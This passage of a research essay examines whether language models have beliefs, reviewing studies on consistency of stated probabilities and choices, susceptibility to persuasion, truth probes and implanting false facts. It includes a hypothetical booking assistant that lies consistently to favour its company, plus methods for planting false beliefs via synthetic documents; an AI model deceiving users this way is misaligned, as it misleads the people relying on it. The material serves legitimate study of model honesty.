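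The standard example of people being fooled by a chatbot is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but once she began talking to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusional thinking. Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining a therapist while knowing that there wasn't one. A person can reasonably imagine that a program is intelligent while believing that it isn't, but believing both would be a contradiction.

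Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. We learn where the town of Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, and we learn the capital of Burkina Faso when Apple's assistant Siri answers "Ouagadougou". Similarly, the traveller could learn about her train by imagining that somebody told her about it. This account explains the assistant's message better than its booking, because her new ticket is real and nothing she imagined caused the assistant to buy it. Mallory applied the theory only to the chatbots that existed in 2023, and accepted that later systems might have intentions of their own.

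### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology" like a library, which passes on what writers believed without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models transmit existing human knowledge and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

One difficulty is that models, unlike libraries, produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first show how a bibliotechnist can explain why these sentences are meaningful. Suppose a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because a chain of causes leads back to an author who used the name for him. But a whole sentence isn't meaningful just because each of its words can be traced to an author in this way. A program that picked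 single words at random from the biography might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the result would be no more meaningful than the same shapes blown into sand by the wind.

A program could replace the name in the original sentence with another. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program preserves the structure that the author gave the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a more general feature, intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit its meaning from human authors. If this is right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion doesn't follow, even if models have no intentions.

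Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem about new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to the revolutionary leader Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, no author of its training text had called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from them.

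The second example is harder for bibliotechnists to explain. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before. On a standard theory proposed by Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing, so bibliotechnists have to find a human who had that intention.

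Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models that had no such training could probably do the task too, and the names they invented would seem just as meaningful.
- **The model's makers.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended all of its readings to refer to temperatures. But suppose one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred to anything.
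- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random generator might produce the same request by chance. The reply would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had intended anything by the request.
- **The reader.** The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that what a machine's words mean depends on what an interpreter could come to know from them. Lederman and Mahowald object that if a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and was reliably followed by rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be a word.

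If the model itself has intentions, we don't need to look for a human who had them. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A bibliotechnist can still say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody while accepting that the model's ordinary sentences are meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this answer. That answer is harder to accept for a coding agent that creates a file, names it and uses the name to reopen it an hour later, though a sceptic could reply that the computer's directory, rather than the agent, connects the name to the file.

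### Belief and consciousness

Some sceptics hold that only a conscious being can believe anything. The American philosopher John Searle argued around 1990 that a state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. On this view, someone in a dreamless sleep can still believe that Paris is the capital of France. His reason was that we always think about things in a particular way. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same thing. Searle thought that no facts about the man's behaviour or brain could fully capture this difference, because it depends on how things seem to him. A machine that could never be conscious would then have no beliefs.

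But a machine's behaviour can reveal differences of this kind. Suppose the 10:40 is also the last direct train of the day, and the assistant has read only that the 10:40 is cancelled. It will leave the 10:40 off a list of departures, but it may still tell another passenger that there is one more direct train. It will stop once it learns that the two are the same train. We can say, without mentioning experience, that the assistant believed the 10:40 was cancelled before it believed the last direct train was. Searle could reply that the assistant only behaves as if it had these beliefs, but he would need to explain what is missing without assuming that belief requires consciousness.

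*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, because we can understand these states without making large assumptions about what the mind is. Further evidence could overturn this reason. The paper recommends greater caution about attributing conscious experience, which is a more demanding notion.

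Even if belief requires consciousness, showing that language models have no beliefs also requires showing that they aren't conscious. Their own statements don't settle this. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little reason to take a model's claims about its own consciousness seriously, and notes that developers have trained some commercial models to deny being conscious and left others freer to discuss it. A denial may therefore show only how the developers trained the model. Someone who is sure that belief requires consciousness, but unsure whether the assistant is conscious, should also be unsure whether the assistant has beliefs. They could still use Schwitzgebel's "belief*" to describe how it behaves.

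### Relying on contested theories

All these arguments depend on philosophical theories that many philosophers reject. Millière and Buckner trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025) examines several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and finds them misguided.

Philosophers developed most of these theories with human beings in mind. Cappelen and Dever think that machine-generated text can be meaningful, and that we should revise and extend the standard theories of meaning to account for it. Theories of belief might need similar changes. If a theory implies that the assistant has no beliefs because it lacks some feature we have, we can ask whether belief requires that feature or whether all the believers we knew about just happened to share it.

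Sceptics can fairly answer that we shouldn't revise a theory of belief whenever a machine fails to fit it, since we could then count even a thermostat as a believer. Those who attribute beliefs to language models also rely on contested theories, including interpretationism and narrow dispositionalism. So the controversy over a sceptic's theory is a reason to be less confident that the assistant has no beliefs, but it isn't evidence that the assistant has any.

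## Whether a model's statements and choices fit together

Dispositionalists and interpretationists can set the sceptics' theories aside and look at what models do. On both views, a single belief has to show up in many kinds of answer and choice. If the travel assistant believes that the 10:40 is probably cancelled, it should give a high probability of cancellation when asked, advise passengers not to wait, and accept a bet at reasonable odds that the train won't run. If these responses varied independently, a dispositionalist would find no pattern of tendencies to call a belief, and an interpretationist could predict nothing by ascribing one.

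A model's choices can be consistent with a belief even if the belief is false. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that all the models it tested were overconfident about completing tasks, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. An overconfident model that takes on too many tasks is still acting consistently with what it seems to believe.

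### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases from each of three fields. In the first, the models read a short patient profile and assessed whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

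Each case had 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing one of five ranges. The other 13 required a decision. One of these was a direct question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four choices in three ways each: as a bet, as a rule to act above a certain probability, and as a choice between two kinds of error, one worse than the other.

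Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above the threshold

t = 1/(r + 1)

A model that reports a 25% chance that a patient has a disease should accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has it and loses 1 otherwise. That bet gains points on average whenever the probability is above 20%, and at 25% the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. The model should decline a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, because the threshold is then 33% and it would lose 0.25 points on average. It should screen the patient if it is told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 20%, or if it is told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

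Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. Their formula for the probability that the model chooses "yes" in a given decision is

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The numbers *a* and *b* are fixed for each type of decision, while *z* varies from case to case. The model is equally likely to choose yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −*a*/*b*. This is the model's actual threshold, which may differ from the correct one. The number *b*, which must be positive, measures how sharply choices change around that threshold.

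If a model's threshold for a bet is exactly right, the formula reduces to

odds of accepting = (r × z / (1 − z))ᵇ

For a model with a degree of belief of 25%, *z*/(1 − *z*) is 1/3, so the odds of accepting are 4/3 to the power *b* for the better bet and 2/3 to the power *b* for the worse one:

| Value of b | Accepts "win 4 or lose 1" | Accepts "win 2 or lose 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% of the time | 40% of the time |
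| 3 | 70% | 23% |
| 10 | 95% | 2% |

The weaker models' choices resembled the top row, leaning the right way but with noise. As models became more capable, their choices came closer to a sharp threshold.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* for new cases from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' responses. Scores for less capable models were much lower.

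Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions. It should have improved them if the models' statements depended on one number and their choices on another. A more flexible formula didn't help either.

An observer who has seen a model make many similar bets may be able to predict the next one just from the model's habits. So Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing a decision and predicted the third. They did the same with the three fields, then changed both the description and the field at once. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with *z* explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but those for weaker models got considerably worse. A formula fitted to a strong model's judgments about kidney patients and survey experiments can therefore help predict how its inferred degree of belief will guide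 its votes in Werewolf, even when the question takes a new form.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. You can therefore learn most of how such a model will choose by asking it how likely the event is.

### The same choice in different words

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same choice lead to different decisions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B showed clear framing effects in Smolin and Wilder's tests. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under a stated rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions and showed almost no framing effects.

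Suppose a weak model says that a patient has a 25% chance of disease and follows a rule to screen patients above 20%, but refuses a bet that wins 4 if she has the disease and loses 1 if she doesn't. These responses look contradictory, but if the model reliably starts accepting the bet once its stated probability reaches 40%, we can still predict its bets from what it says. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that affect all their choices, but don't convert them accurately into probabilities. The model may instead be risk-averse, which could make refusing the bet reasonable. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether framing effects are irrational.

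Chisholm's point about desires also applies here, because a refused bet is evidence that the model lacks the belief only if we know what the model wants. A bet for points is a cleaner test than a train booking, but it still assumes that the model values twice as many points twice as much.

### What changes when the model reasons again

The hidden number can also differ between two runs of the same model on the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per field five times, without asking for a number. They then drew five independent probability estimates from each piece of reasoning, for a total of 750 per model in each field. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

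One run of the travel assistant might focus on the railway's notice and estimate a 90% chance of cancellation, while another focuses on the station website and estimates 60%. In the experiment, responses usually predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different ones. But estimates based on different reasoning still had some predictive value, so the runs also shared something. This fits the suggestion that some beliefs belong to the instance and others to the trained network.

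To test consistency, researchers often ask for a probability in one conversation and a choice in another, so that the model can't make the second answer match the first. But if each conversation's instance is a separate believer, the test compares one believer's statement with another's choice. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability. Stronger models mostly kept to these rules within one conversation, but this is easier because the model can see its earlier answers and fit the later ones to them.

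### Bets, searches and diagnoses

Other researchers have found many cases where models' choices don't match what they say. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and measured each model's confidence in the answer. They then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100.

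If a trader wants to maximise the average logarithm of her wealth, a standard way of limiting risk, and believes that the event has probability *p* when the market gives it a lower probability *m*, she should stake this fraction of her money on "yes":

(p − m) / (1 − m)

At a market probability of 45.4%, a trader who believes the chance is 60% should stake about $27 of her $100 on "yes". If she cares only about her average winnings, she should stake all of it. Either way she should bet on "yes", so the side a model chooses is informative even if the model is bad at working out the amount.

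Every model except Gemma 2 always chose the right side in a practice round with a fair coin. On the real questions, no model bet in line with its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not. Yet each model's bets usually agreed across the two goals, maximising average winnings and maximising average log wealth. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, but it wasn't the confidence that Pal and colleagues measured.

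One possible reason is that the betting prompt showed the market's probability, while the sample prompt for measuring confidence didn't. A model may sensibly treat the market as evidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because someone who moves from 60% towards a market probability of 45.4% should still bet on "yes", just with less money. The betting prompt also invited the model to reason, whereas one of the methods for measuring confidence allowed only a one-letter answer. New reasoning can produce a new estimate, as Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests, and here the new estimate might fall below the market's.

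Pal and colleagues also gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool, and told them to use it only if they were unsure. Consistent models should search more often when their confidence is low. Most did to some extent, but for Mistral and Llama, one of the two measures of confidence was almost unrelated to how often they searched.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a related failure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model should then answer only if it is more than 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly kept answering when the penalties were high. They would have lost far fewer points if their stated confidence had determined when they declined. The mismatch may come from the models' preferences rather than their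 beliefs, since a system with a strong tendency to answer will do so even when it expects to be wrong.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that don't require knowing a model's preferences. They gave four medical tasks to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning). The tasks involved heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

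Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to have heart disease more often than the other 80, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

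Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed. So the stated probabilities helped explain the choices but didn't fully capture what guided them.

The models did worse when the researchers checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 50% risk and non-smokers a 20% risk. If the model isn't told whether a patient from the group smokes, it should give that patient a 35% risk. The models typically broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those with the most consistent choices didn't necessarily have the most consistent probabilities. A model can therefore act on a probability that is inconsistent with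 its other probabilities.

### Learning from evidence

Degrees of belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose the assistant starts with a 10% probability that the 10:40 is cancelled. It expects a cancellation notice 90% of the time if the train is cancelled and 5% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, its degree of belief after seeing a notice should be

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

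*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared models' updates with those that Bayes' rule gives from the models' own probabilities. With some methods of taking in evidence, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, but with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often performed better than exact calculation.

This can happen when the starting probabilities are wrong. If the railway posts a false notice only 0.5% of the time, the correct answer in the example is 95%. An assistant that jumps straight to 95% contradicts its own numbers but gets closer to the truth. Its responses to notices may reflect what it has learned about railways better than the figures it gives when asked. A dispositionalist could therefore give more weight to how the assistant responds to notices than to what it says about them.

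*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that larger and more capable base models followed Bayes' rule more closely. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models of various families and ages still updated inaccurately if they didn't write out their reasoning. Updating can also get worse over long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs during repeated games and found that they changed by about the right amount in early rounds but too little later on. The model's stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than its internal ones in the early rounds, and they also got worse with time.

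### How far the findings conflict

Smolin and Wilder's results look much more favourable than Pal and colleagues', but the two studies have no models in common. The older and smaller models that Pal and colleagues tested may resemble the weaker ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, whose choices were also noisy and sensitive to framing. Yamin and colleagues, who include Wilder, found only small mismatches in the strongest models they tested.

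The studies also set different standards. Pal and colleagues used a model's stated confidence and counted a bet as inconsistent if it didn't follow from that number. Smolin and Wilder estimated each model's actual threshold from its behaviour, so a model that always demanded unusually good odds could still score well for predictability. Their tests on new descriptions and new fields were stricter, and the weaker models did badly on them.

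Greater capability doesn't fully explain why some models act more consistently on their confidence. Across their experiments, Pal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between how well a model did a task and how consistently it acted on its confidence. Consistency had a correlation of only about 0.2 with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matched its actual rate of correct answers. Both figures are rough because they come from seven models. Running the Metaculus bets on GPT-5.6 Terra would show more directly whether the inconsistency has gone away or whether Smolin and Wilder's decisions were easier.

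Pal and colleagues think the mismatch may come partly from poor ways of measuring confidence and partly from fragile behaviour. They measured confidence in up to three ways: by asking the model for it, by reading off the probability the model gave to "true" when asked about its own answer, and by repeating a question 100 times and counting how often the answer stayed the same. The choice of method affected the results. In the test where users challenged its answers, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score was 0.59 using repeated questions and only 0.04 using the probability of "true", on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Both scores were based on the same responses to the challenges.

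### Giving way under pressure

In that test, Pal and colleagues waited for a model to answer and then said the answer was wrong. Changing the answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a user's objection is some evidence. But a model should keep confident answers more often than doubtful ones. With confidence measured by the second method, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model on many tasks, scored 0.44.

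Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, applied more sustained pressure. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o then wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, claims of credibility or appeals to emotion. After each of up to four messages, they asked the original question again and recorded a bare "yes" or "no", then removed this exchange so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

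They measured robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model began with the right answer and switched to the wrong one. The results for the plain messages, before the researchers added tactics such as a politer tone or supporting statistics, were:

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
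| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The smaller Qwen model resisted persuasion better on average than the larger one, so greater size did not guarantee greater resistance. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give way sooner. Extra training on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness to 98.6 but left the Llama models below 14. All six models are much less capable than today's best, so these figures mainly show how much resistance to persuasion can vary with training.

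Llama 3.2-3B usually abandoned its initially correct answers after the first message, so by Schwitzgebel's conditions, it is hard to say that it believed them. A model that changed its answers only after several detailed arguments is a less clear case. It had no way to check whether the arguments were false, and a person who trusted the same source might also have changed her mind.

It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only their answers. Huang and colleagues asked for a bare answer because a model may reject a claim in its reply and still shift its position. But they asked in the same conversation, so a model that tends to agree with users could have been agreeing again. A choice that depends on the claim would be better evidence. For example, if a passenger insists that the 10:40 is running and the assistant agrees, we could see whether it also gives up her seat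 on the 9:15.

Models can be inconsistent even without pressure. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose something in secret and answer yes-or-no questions while a user tried to guess it. The models struggled to keep their answers consistent with one choice. Because the choice was secret, the conversation contained no record of it for the model to consult. The assistant can still consult the notice about the 10:40, because it remains in the text.

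### Comparison with people

Smolin and Wilder point out that people's statements, bets and probabilities don't fit together perfectly either, and that asking someone about a belief can change it. If belief required perfect consistency, we would have to deny that people have beliefs.

In some tests, models and people do about equally well. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the final estimates of people, GPT-4o and Claude with the estimates that Bayes' rule gives from their own earlier answers. All came fairly close to the rule, but none matched it exactly. When asked about a person who made this kind of judgement, however, Claude always gave the lowest possible rating for fairness.

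Models and people can be inconsistent to a similar degree but in different ways. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say whether a reply has changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the part of the poster and judged whether each reply would change their opinion. They disagreed with the real poster in 41% to 46% of cases, when guessing would give about 50%. People responded more to new ideas, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with each other much more than with people.

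This experiment tested how well models imitate someone else's change of mind, not how they change their own. It still suggests that we can't assume a model will give up a belief for the reasons that would persuade a person. For an interpretationist, this makes it harder to ascribe beliefs to models by analogy with ourselves, but it doesn't count against a model having beliefs if its own pattern is predictable.

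### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all their measurements and still deny that their hidden number is a belief. A model could have learned separate rules for estimating risk, placing bets and recommending tests, and all three might respond consistently to old age and diabetes because both raise the risk of kidney disease. The patient's profile would then explain the agreement without any shared belief. The branching experiment makes this less likely, because the profile stayed the same while estimates and choices varied together. But the sceptic can reply that both were responding to the same written reasoning.

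If a model's reasoning leads it to a stable estimate that guides its later choices, dispositionalists and interpretationists can say that the model acquired the belief through that reasoning. Representationalists need more evidence, because Block's lookup machine could pass the same tests if its programmers had filled in the answers consistently.

A consistent liar could also pass these tests. Yamin and colleagues say their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Suppose the booking company earns more on the 9:15, and its assistant internally represents the 10:40 as running but always speaks and acts as if it were cancelled. The assistant would give a high probability of cancellation, recommend the 9:15 and accept bets against the 10:40, and an observer would infer a value of *z* close to 1. To discover the lie, someone would have to catch the assistant in a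 situation where it had no reason to pretend, or find the contrary information in its activations.

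## Whether models represent some statements as true

A model that lies consistently can pass behavioural tests like those of Smolin and Wilder, so researchers also look for lies in its activations. They usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations to tell true statements from false ones.

### How to build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard recipe. They start with statements whose truth isn't in doubt, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones of the same form. They run each statement through a model and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, for each statement. They subtract the average list, *μ*, and look for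 the list of weights *w* that makes the following formula fit the true and false labels best:

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction. Suppose each statement had two activations instead of 4,096, and *w* were (2, −1). If a statement's activations were (1.5, 0.5) after subtracting the average, its score would be 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probe would give it a 92% probability of being true. A statement at (−1, 0.4) would score −2.4 and get 8%.

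Researchers then test the probe on new statements. They often report its AUROC, which is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

If the assistant said that the 10:40 was cancelled while a good probe gave a high score to "the 10:40 is running", we would have reason to suspect a lie. But a high AUROC shows only that the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones. That information may be about something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether most people would say the statement, and the model may not use it.

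The method dates from 2022 and 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained non-linear classifiers, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these failed on negated sentences. Burns and colleagues used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so they didn't need statements labeled true or false. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), they showed that a model can represent the facts correctly while giving a wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark then found truth directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

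### Layers and conversations

The choice of layer may explain part of the failure on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of this kind as true or false almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they misclassified almost all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because the activations there mostly reflect a mixture of truth and whether the sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the activations represent truth and negation separately, and the same kind of probe classifies both sorts of sentence well.

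More seriously, the direction can reverse its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations to distinguish right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one that also had to work on opposite day.

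The new probe's scores also reversed, but only on some questions. Lampinen and colleagues replayed an existing conversation in which a chatbot gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. Gemma's representations of basic science stayed roughly the same, but on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the answer that scored as less factual at the start scored as more factual by the end. Gemma hadn't written the conversation, and a script by a different model could have the same effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

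Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the probe measures what is true according to the current persona, which would make it less useful for detecting lies. A model playing a character who believes the 10:40 is cancelled might represent the cancellation as true, even if the railway's notice had shown that the train was running.

### Implanted facts

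Researchers can test more than a probe's score if they choose what the model is supposed to believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false statements, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted statement resembles knowledge from the model's original training. They checked whether the model applies the statement in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the statement when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations for the statement resemble those for true ones.

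They chose facts with four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
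| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared three ways of implanting these facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions per fact and the researchers kept the most effective. The second was direct editing, which changes selected weights so that, for example, the model completes "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

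The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers wrote a description of a world in which the fact is true, and a language model turned it into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained the model further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To test generality, they set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake, they asked for code for a smart oven, advice on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted and trained models both used the implanted facts widely, though they used the egregious ones less. Directly edited models' responses often reflected one consequence of a fact but not the others.

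### Why prompted facts collapse and trained ones mostly survive

The prompted models were much worse at sticking to the false facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude argue against each fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while trained models mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious ones, and often tried to convince Claude that Claude was wrong.

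A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can still draw on everything it learned about baking at 350°F when its answer is challenged. Slocum and colleagues also saw a similar pattern when they told a model to *pretend* that a fact was true. It answered direct questions as if the fact were true but didn't keep this up under scrutiny. Prompted models may therefore have been doing something close to what the clerk does when he plans for a cancellation he doesn't expect.

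The travel assistant also gets its information about the 10:40 from text in its context, but its weights contain no record that today's train is running. A passenger's objection might still sway it, but it has no stored fact to return to. So the collapse of prompted beliefs about cakes doesn't show that everything a model picks up during a conversation is pretence.

Training changes a model's weights, and the change spreads further when the documents are more varied. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the fact as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to apply it in indirect tasks. A model trained on recipes, oven manuals and safety guidance that all give the 450°F figure can arrive at it in many ways, and challenging one of them leaves the others in place.

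More reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen 3 32B's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still chose 450°F. Across these experiments, models changed position during their reasoning at most 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that these models may never have learned to question their own beliefs, so the result may not hold for newer models with better training in reasoning.

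Slocum and colleagues also tried putting a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the models could point out the notice when asked. The only training that fully prevented belief in the facts used conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend. These results count against describing the method as persuasion by evidence. The implanted belief may work like any other, but the model didn't acquire it by weighing whether the documents were reliable.

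### What a stricter probe still detects

Slocum and colleagues first applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. They counted a fact as implanted only if the probe scored the false version as true and the correct version as false. Most facts that weren't egregious passed this test, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. The prompted facts passed even though the models abandoned them when challenged, so a good score on an ordinary probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

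They then built a probe to find the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the new probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Since some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

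This stricter probe identified most of the false facts. Among those implanted by training on documents, it missed every event dated after the original training data ended and three of the five earlier events. No single direction that worked for the other topics separated these missed facts from real knowledge.

Plausible false facts may be harder to detect because less of the model's training data contradicts them. That data contained nothing about Indonesia's plans in January 2025, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with every physics textbook in it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false version of a fact accounted for about 60% of the variation in how successfully training implanted it.

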